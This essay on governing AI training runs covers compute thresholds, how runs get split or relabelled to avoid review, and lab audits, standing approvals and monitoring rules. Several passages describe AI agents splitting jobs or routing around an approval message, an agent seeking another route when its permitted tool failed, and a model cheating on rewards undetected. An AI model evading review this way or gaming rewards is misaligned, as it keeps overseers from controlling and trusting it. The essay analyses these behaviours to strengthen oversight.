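| Behavior | Just below the threshold | Just above it | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Surplus | Gap of the same size | Plans that shrank before launch |
| Splitting | Surplus larger than the gap, perhaps spread over several bins | Gap | Similar runs by one team, or runs that continue each other |
| Relabelling | No surplus | Gap, if the count leaves out exempt work | Growth in the exempt category |
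| Innocent clustering | Surplus | No gap | The same surplus before the rule existed |

Mergers cluster at the $50 million threshold partly because people favor round numbers and Congress chose a round number as the threshold. Wollmann's appendix counts 293 deals worth exactly $50 million, but only between 5 and 10 in each of the nearest $100,000-wide bins. Deals also clustered at other round values, with 200 worth about $45 million and 142 worth about $55 million. Analysts can check for this effect by looking for similar spikes at values where no rule applies. An analysis described by Financial Forum combined such checks with statistical tests and inspection of the graphs.

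Even a clear result can't show which runs moved. In the example above, 100 of the 160 runs just below the threshold would have been there anyway, so a randomly chosen one has a 37.5% chance of having moved, and it would be unfair to accuse its author on that basis.

The count also doesn't show why a run moved below the threshold. A researcher may trim a run to meet a deadline, and the laboratory may welcome the saving. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that companies generally want to grow but treat compute as a cost to cut. A developer may therefore have kept a model just below a legal threshold to save money.

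### Loopholes in AI law

Developers face similar incentives when a law sets a threshold for a whole model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways a developer could get a more capable model without using the training compute that a law counts. The paper doesn't document any company doing this to avoid a law.

| Technique | Why a threshold may miss it | Their recommendation |
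|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | A law may count only the original training | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | The new model benefits from compute spent on an earlier one | Assume a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one | Both models may be below the threshold | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
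| Using much more compute to run the model | The law counts only training | Take this compute into account as well |

Some of these gaps came from the wording of particular laws. The revoked US executive order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold, so a developer could have started with a model at 10^25 FLOP and kept training it without the added compute bringing it under the bill. The EU's cumulative rule closes this gap by counting fine-tuning.

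Pistillo and Villalobos derive the 15% figure from a scaling law. They estimate that the loss of otherwise similar models varies by about 1%, so they look for a 2% fall before they accept that a model has improved. In the law they use, loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer needs about 14.4% more compute for a detectable improvement, so the limit is rounded up to 15%. It applies to the total, so several smaller rounds of fine-tuning count as one large one. The limit is preferred to counting all fine-tuning partly because there is so much of it. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

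The 15% rule works for disguised pre-training, in which a developer trains on general data but calls the later stages fine-tuning. It doesn't work for low-compute methods that can greatly improve a model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for example, added only about 5% to the cost of its base model, well below the 15% limit. The formula is based on the assumption that extra compute helps as much as it would in ordinary pre-training, but it helps far more when used for these methods.

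Developers could also avoid a threshold set for a single facility by spreading training over several data centers. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned early on that such a rule could encourage this. Rahman (2026) simulated the approach in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a run could exceed every existing or proposed limit on model compute while each site stayed too small to need registration. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes this unattractive at present, and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites.

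Ansari adds that a cloud provider's billing records cover only its own machines, so nobody sees the total usage of a customer who uses several providers. A laboratory that rents from two clouds and owns a cluster has the same problem on a smaller scale, but it can solve it more easily than a regulator can because it pays all the bills.

### Splitting without intent

AI agents could split work without anyone intending to avoid review. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find the best learning rate for a new model. The agent sensibly launches 40 runs of 4 × 10^21 FLOP each, for a total of 1.6 × 10^23. The researcher sees only the final recommendation, and a scheduler that checks each run separately finds none above the threshold.

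Several agents can divide a project, each with its own small budget, so that no single agent's records contain the total. An agent that hits a limit on job length might save its model and start a new job from the saved copy. This is normal practice, but after enough restarts the jobs together last as long as a large training run.

An AI agent could also avoid review without any plan to deceive. Its task is to get a result, and a scheduler message that its run needs approval looks like any other error. The agent may respond to a memory error by making the job smaller and trying again, and it could respond to the approval message in the same way.

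No one has published evidence that agents split or relabel work to stay below compute thresholds. But OpenAI's search agent looked for another route when its permitted tool failed in September 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will stop and ask. A laboratory can reduce the risk by giving each assignment a total compute budget that covers every run the agent and its helpers launch. It can also set the scheduler to hold a run if the agent was recently told to seek approval for a larger version of it.

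### Adding up related runs

The most direct remedy for splitting is to add up the compute of related runs, which requires a rule for deciding which runs are related. This is fairly simple for a chain of runs, because records link each model to its predecessor. The software can count the compute added to each model since its last review. If a team split run C into four runs of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the first would start immediately, but the second would bring the count to 1.5 × 10^23 and would have to wait for a review, which would reset the count to zero.

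This count misses parallel runs because they don't continue each other. A laboratory could instead add up each team's runs over a period. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud providers could help regulators, notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on the compute used for any single piece of work. If a team used less than 10^23 FLOP in a week, none of its experiments that week can have exceeded the threshold, even if they were split into many runs.

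The length of the period determines how much work this creates. Suppose the invented laboratory has 100 equally busy teams, and the sizes of its 1,800 medium-sized runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each team's runs below the threshold would use about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP in an average week, less than half the threshold. Over a quarter they would use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so nearly every team would need a review each time. A weekly total would mostly flag unusual weeks, but a researcher could stay below the threshold by spreading an experiment over a month.

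Casper and colleagues also suggest that regulators treat companies that formally work together on a model as one developer. They would leave free resources out of a model's compute total, except for parts the developer itself recently released, perhaps within the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-trained model and continue from it without counting the compute already used. They want an itemized report as well, though they acknowledge that this takes work and exposes sensitive information to more people.

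### Counting the base model

Counting the base model's compute prevents a researcher from staying below the threshold by doing a small run on a strong model. However, every run on a strong model would then exceed the threshold. If half of the hypothetical laboratory's runs start from such a model, 11,000 runs a quarter would need review, and its reviewers can finish only 300.

The 15% rule, by contrast, would be too lenient. If the laboratory's strongest model took 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning would begin to count only at 1.5 × 10^24, which is 15 times the laboratory's review threshold. It would be more practical for the choice of base model to determine which questions the author must answer. Every run on a strong model could require a short automatic check of its tools and network access, with a person involved only if the answers differ from those in an approved safety case.

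### Rules against avoidance

Forbidding people to arrange runs to avoid review may not stop them. Wollmann notes in an appendix that US merger law bans companies from manipulating a deal's value to escape notification, and he expected large penalties to discourage it. Kepler and colleagues still found a surplus of deals below the threshold. A ban on false values doesn't stop companies from agreeing to terms that really do lower a deal's value, and it is hard to prove why they chose those terms.

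A rule that ignores motive, like the European court's, is easier to apply. The laboratory could let reviewers treat several runs as one experiment whenever they answer the same question or build the same model, without having to accuse anyone. Researchers couldn't always tell in advance whether a reviewer would combine their runs, but written examples would help, such as a statement that testing settings side by side counts as one experiment.

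### Random audits

An audit can find relabelled work, which adding up FLOP won't catch. Audits work best where avoidance is most likely. In the bunching example, an auditor who picked five runs at random from the bin just below the threshold would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that had been moved down from above it. The auditor might not recognize that run, but could ask to see earlier versions of its plan, which the software should have kept.

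Audits are a weak deterrent if researchers only lose time to them. If avoiding review saves two days and the laboratory audits 5% of the runs just below the threshold, an audit would have to take 40 days of the researcher's time to cancel the advantage. At an audit rate of 50%, it would have to take four days. Auditing half of those runs would take nearly as much work as lowering the threshold slightly, which would give researchers a new threshold to avoid. Audits also interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, so auditors should examine records first and question researchers only if something is missing.

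### Making it easy to be honest

People have less reason to avoid review if reporting a run takes little effort. Wollmann suggests a simpler form of disclosure for small mergers, which would inform the government without burdening companies. A laboratory could ask for a one-line notice for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and let them start immediately. The invented laboratory would receive about 900 notices a quarter. At five minutes each, reading them would take one person about nine working days.

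Researchers also need a way to correct a label after a run has started, because experiments can change along the way. Someone who discovers that a "storage test" involves the strongest model should be able to report this without losing the run or being blamed for the original label. If the run has no dangerous access, it could continue while a reviewer looks at it that day. If it does, the software should pause it and save its state. The researcher would lose a few hours, so the laboratory would have to keep a reviewer available at short notice, who would sometimes have nothing to do. Some researchers might also make a habit of starting first and correcting the label later. The laboratory could use records of late corrections to see who does this often, but if it punished every late correction, people would stop reporting them.

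## What could be used to sort experiments besides compute?

A laboratory can sort experiments by five facts besides compute: which model an experiment starts from, which tools and networks it can reach, what data or task it uses, what it is for, and how unfamiliar it is. The laboratory can know all five before launch, but some are much easier to get wrong than others.

### The base model

Experiments could be sorted by the capability of the model they use. The software that loads a model can record which one it is, so nobody has to rely on a form, and the team that tested the model knows how capable it is. This criterion separates run A, the small new architecture, from run B, reinforcement learning on the strongest model, although both use 10^21 FLOP. It also covers evaluations, which use no training compute.

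The laboratory has to decide which models count as strong. It could use a benchmark score or name a reference model, as OpenAI did in its August 2026 rules for models "of Sol capability or higher". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship of a family of three, but OpenAI treats all three, including the cheaper Terra and Luna, as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A rule that starts at Sol may therefore leave out two models that OpenAI's own framework puts at the same level.

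Test results can also mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats tests as proxies for real behavior and warns that a model's rating can be too high or too low if the model notices it is being tested. In its later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had found no signs of misalignment that severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this behavior, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

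A model saved halfway through training may have no test results. The safest default is to give it the tier of the strongest model it came from or learned from, until someone tests it.

### Tools and network access

The engineers who run a cluster can see which permissions a job requests. This is also the only trigger that a laboratory can enforce. If the cluster blocks everything a job hasn't requested, a researcher who forgets to declare a tool can't use it. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

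Sorting by access separates runs that use the same compute and base model, such as run B in a sealed sandbox and run B with a live connection. However, the requested permissions show only what the designers meant to allow. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

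### Data and task

The person who built a dataset or environment knows the most about it, but usually also wants to use it. A separate team can examine it once and record the result for every later run. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend this kind of check for training data, with AI agents doing some of the cleaning and people reviewing it by hand.

OpenAI also uses task type to decide how much security a workload needs. Its strictest requirements apply to work with Astra or its cyber models, and to all other cyber-related workloads.

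Reviewers can misjudge data because its effect depends on context. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, but not when the user's request gave a good reason for the code. Reviewers can also misjudge tasks, because a broken one looks normal until a model attempts it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved. This would be a good question for a review form because the answer can be checked.

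This trigger can catch a small fine-tuning run on a weak model with no tools, such as one that trains a biology model on virus genomes. The run would look harmless if judged only by its compute, base model and network access.

### Purpose

Before an experiment launches, a reviewer has little more than the author's word for its purpose. Authors can make an honest mistake about the purpose, like the engineer whose storage test runs the strongest model, or choose a description that avoids review.

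A stated purpose is therefore a good reason to raise an experiment's tier but a poor reason to lower it. A researcher who says they want to train a model to cheat has no motive to make that up, and reviewers would want to know it even if the run uses very little compute.

Experiments can also be prioritized by purpose. When OpenAI moved its workloads to more secure environments in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. That research was delayed less but still had to meet the new security requirements.

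### A working definition of novelty

Every experiment is new in some way, or there would be little reason to run it. SLAC's safety form simply asks whether any features are new to the organization and leaves the answer to the people filling it in. A machine learning laboratory can be more precise because software can search its records. Here are four possible definitions, applied to the invented laboratory's runs:

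| A run is novel if... | Runs that qualify | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier run had the same combination of model, method, data and tools | A, B, D and perhaps C | Nearly every run qualifies |
| Its result differs from the forecast | None before launch | Nobody knows until it is too late for review |
| No approved safety analysis covers the ways it could fail | A, and B and D until someone writes one | Someone must already have judged the risk |
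| It is the first to use some component | A, and B and D the first time | Familiar components can interact badly |

Suppose the laboratory has 10 base models, 20 training methods, 50 datasets and 5 sets of tools. They make 50,000 combinations, more than twice the number of runs it makes in a quarter, but only 85 components. Counting first uses is therefore much more manageable. A workable definition would be:

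*A run is novel if it uses an architecture, training method, kind of data or tool that no reviewed run at the laboratory has used, or uses a familiar one with a model from a higher capability tier than before.*

The second half of the definition matters because a familiar tool can be dangerous when a stronger model uses it. Run C, the familiar pre-training run, isn't novel. Run B is novel the first time the laboratory lets a model this strong execute code during training, and again when a model in a higher tier replaces that one.

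Someone still has to decide whether a small change to an algorithm makes it a new method. It would help if one person kept the list of components and published past decisions. The forecast test is also worth keeping as a check on results. If run A's model turns out far better than expected, the laboratory should review the architecture before anyone trains a larger version.

Familiarity is only weak evidence of safety. If a method goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that its first 20 runs will all go well. The laboratory can stop calling the method new after those 20 runs, but it should keep monitoring it.

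### Anthropic's environment review

Anthropic reviews reinforcement learning environments individually and can use one that passes in many runs. The system began with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which tended to cheat on its rewards in ways Anthropic didn't detect until late in training. The company started with a few automated checks and eventually reviewed every environment automatically, before and during training runs. A person had to rule on each environment the software flagged.

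This system fell behind in spring 2026, which led to the month-long freeze in April. Environment owners used the time to test and fix their environments, while other teams rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and each one needed a fix and a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

The faults included broken tasks and misconfigurations, so fewer than 10% of environments may have been dangerous. But if only a tenth of the flagged ones could teach a model to cheat, that would still be 1 environment in 100, and a run that used 500 environments would include about five of them.

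Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags because reviewers had wrongly dismissed some. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals to estimate how often this happens, since its post doesn't give a rate.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an updated monitor. These environments were effectively in a top review tier because of their tasks, regardless of the size of the run.

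### OpenAI's monitoring rules

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules depend on model capability and tool use. The general rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. On August 7 OpenAI added a broader rule for Astra that covers any use of the model with tools. Neither rule sets a minimum run size, so both apply to a ten-minute test.

OpenAI also monitored most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking by late October, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents remained outside monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. That share is small, but unusual experiments are especially likely to use such setups.

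The monitoring overhead is about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its compute, the overhead would be 2% of the total, and if it monitored half, 10%.

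Monitoring is cheap compared with human review for a run like B, which uses about 1,400 chip-hours to generate its attempts. If monitoring adds 20%, it uses 280 chip-hours, which cost about $560 at $2 per chip-hour, while a two-day review costs $4,000.

The rules also take up people's time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A short evaluation could finish before anyone looks at it, so monitoring can't replace a secure sandbox.

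### Standing approval

A standing approval lets a laboratory review a class of routine experiments once and then allow each member of the class to start without waiting. OpenAI's practice of linking many workloads to one safety case works in a similar way. The approval has to say exactly what it covers. One for runs like C might read as follows:

- pre-training from random weights with the current recipe
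- up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP per run
- datasets from the approved list only
- no tools and no network access
- valid for six months, or until the recipe changes

Software can check all these conditions when the job starts. Suppose that 150 of the invented laboratory's 200 largest runs each quarter are familiar pre-training, covered by five approvals. Each approval deserves a longer review, say six days, because it affects so many runs. The five reviews take 30 reviewer-days, compared with 300 for reviewing the 150 runs separately. The total for large runs falls from 400 reviewer-days to 130, leaving 470 of the 600 available for other work.

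The drawback is that one mistake in an approval affects every run that relies on it, as the misunderstanding about the network did in Anthropic's evaluations. So an approval should lapse as soon as anyone finds a flaw in it, even if that stops dozens of runs.

### Automated screening

Software can examine every run and send only suspicious ones to a person. But most runs are harmless, so even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 22 of the invented laboratory's 22,000 runs are bad, and the software flags 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the others. It would flag about 20 bad runs and 1,100 harmless ones, or roughly 55 false alarms for each real problem.

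Under those conditions, people soon start dismissing flags out of habit. This may explain some of the mistakes at Anthropic, but faults were common enough there that false alarms probably don't explain all of them. A lab can reduce the problem by giving reviewers fewer, better flags or by requiring a written reason for each dismissal.

### Random checks of the lowest tier

A laboratory also needs to know what its triggers miss, and a random check of the lowest tier is the simplest way to find out. If a fraction f of the runs is bad, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

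n ≈ 3 / f

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This number of checks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run.

| Share of runs that are bad | Checks needed | Working time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1 day |
| 1% | 300 | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 94 days |

The formula assumes that the person checking recognizes every bad run they check. If they recognize only half, they need twice as many checks. Finding one bad run also doesn't remove the rest. If 0.1% of the invented laboratory's 20,000 smallest runs are bad, 3,000 checks would find three of the 20 bad runs on average. Random checks are therefore better for discovering a kind of problem than for stopping individual runs.

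Spot checks work better when the laboratory samples each category of work separately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left the filters off for about eleven months, until April 2026. The gap affected the whole category, so checking whether the filters had run on just one of those chats would have exposed it.

OpenAI uses random checks while runs are in progress. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screening. If the screening had missed 59 separate problems, this sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. All activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skips the first screening and goes straight to the further review.

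### The four runs under two rules

The invented laboratory could combine the triggers in the following rule. An experiment needs a full review if any of these is true:

- it uses 10^23 FLOP or more
- it gives a strong model tools
- its data, task or stated purpose is on a list of hazards
- it does something novel with a strong model, including using it as a teacher

If a standing approval covers a run, it replaces the review. A novel run on a weak model needs only a notice. All other runs start immediately, subject to random checks.

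| Run | Compute alone | Combined rule | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new architecture, 10^21 FLOP | Starts at once | Starts after a notice; review before anyone scales it up | Novel, but weak and without tools |
| B: reinforcement learning, 10^21 FLOP | Starts at once | Full review the first time, then standing approval | Strongest model can execute code |
| C: familiar pre-training, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Full review | Starts under standing approval | Known recipe, no tools |
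| D: distillation, 10^22 FLOP | Starts at once | Full review the first time; the small model keeps its teacher's tier until tested | Strongest model is the teacher |

The compute rule requires review only for run C, which the combined rule allows under an approval. The differences between real experiments would be less clear-cut, and the two rules would often lead to the same decision.

The combined rule also depends heavily on standing approvals. After reviewing the large runs, the reviewers have time for 235 two-day reviews a quarter. If half of the laboratory's 22,000 runs start from a strong model and all of those use tools, standing approvals have to cover about 98% of them. If they cover only 90%, reviewers would get 1,100 requests and the backlog would grow.

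### More forms and more arguments

Five extra triggers could mean a long form for every run. If the form took five minutes, filling it in for 22,000 runs a quarter would take about 230 working days, the work of nearly four full-time people. Software can fill in the compute, base model, tools and dataset from the job itself, so researchers should only have to state the purpose.

False alarms also add up. If each of five triggers wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 10%, or about 2,100 runs a quarter. A laboratory should therefore drop a trigger that rarely catches a harmful run, even if it sounds sensible.

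The objection about judgment is harder to answer. Researchers can check whether a run exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but they can reasonably disagree about whether it is novel or "cyber-related". An author who wants to start today will argue for the answer that leads to less review. The laboratory could have two people independently sort the same 100 runs and count how often they disagree. If they often disagree about one trigger, that trigger needs a clearer definition or a list of examples. Some disagreement will remain, and the person who settles it shouldn't be the author or the author's manager.

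These burdens are a good reason to start with the base model and access. Software can record both, and sorting by them would have picked out all the incidents of summer 2026. Data and task come next, because one check can serve many runs. Novelty and purpose take the most judgment to assess, so a laboratory could use them only for strong models at first.

### Regulating companies instead

Some writers on AI policy would regulate companies instead of models or runs. A government might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, then examine how it manages risk across all its work. A company couldn't avoid oversight by splitting a run or changing its label, because all its experiments would be covered. The government also wouldn't have to update a technical threshold each time training methods change. California already does this in part by tying its heavier duties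 to a developer's revenue.

A threshold based on spending or revenue can miss a small company with a dangerous model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1 cost $294,000, and a company that starts from someone else's open model doesn't have to pay for pre-training. A threshold low enough to include such companies would also cover many harmless ones.

Company-based rules also leave each company to decide which experiments to review. The company knows more than a regulator does but has a stronger interest in speed. A law could cover companies and still set duties for particular activities. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* supports amending SB 53, California's frontier AI law, to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.
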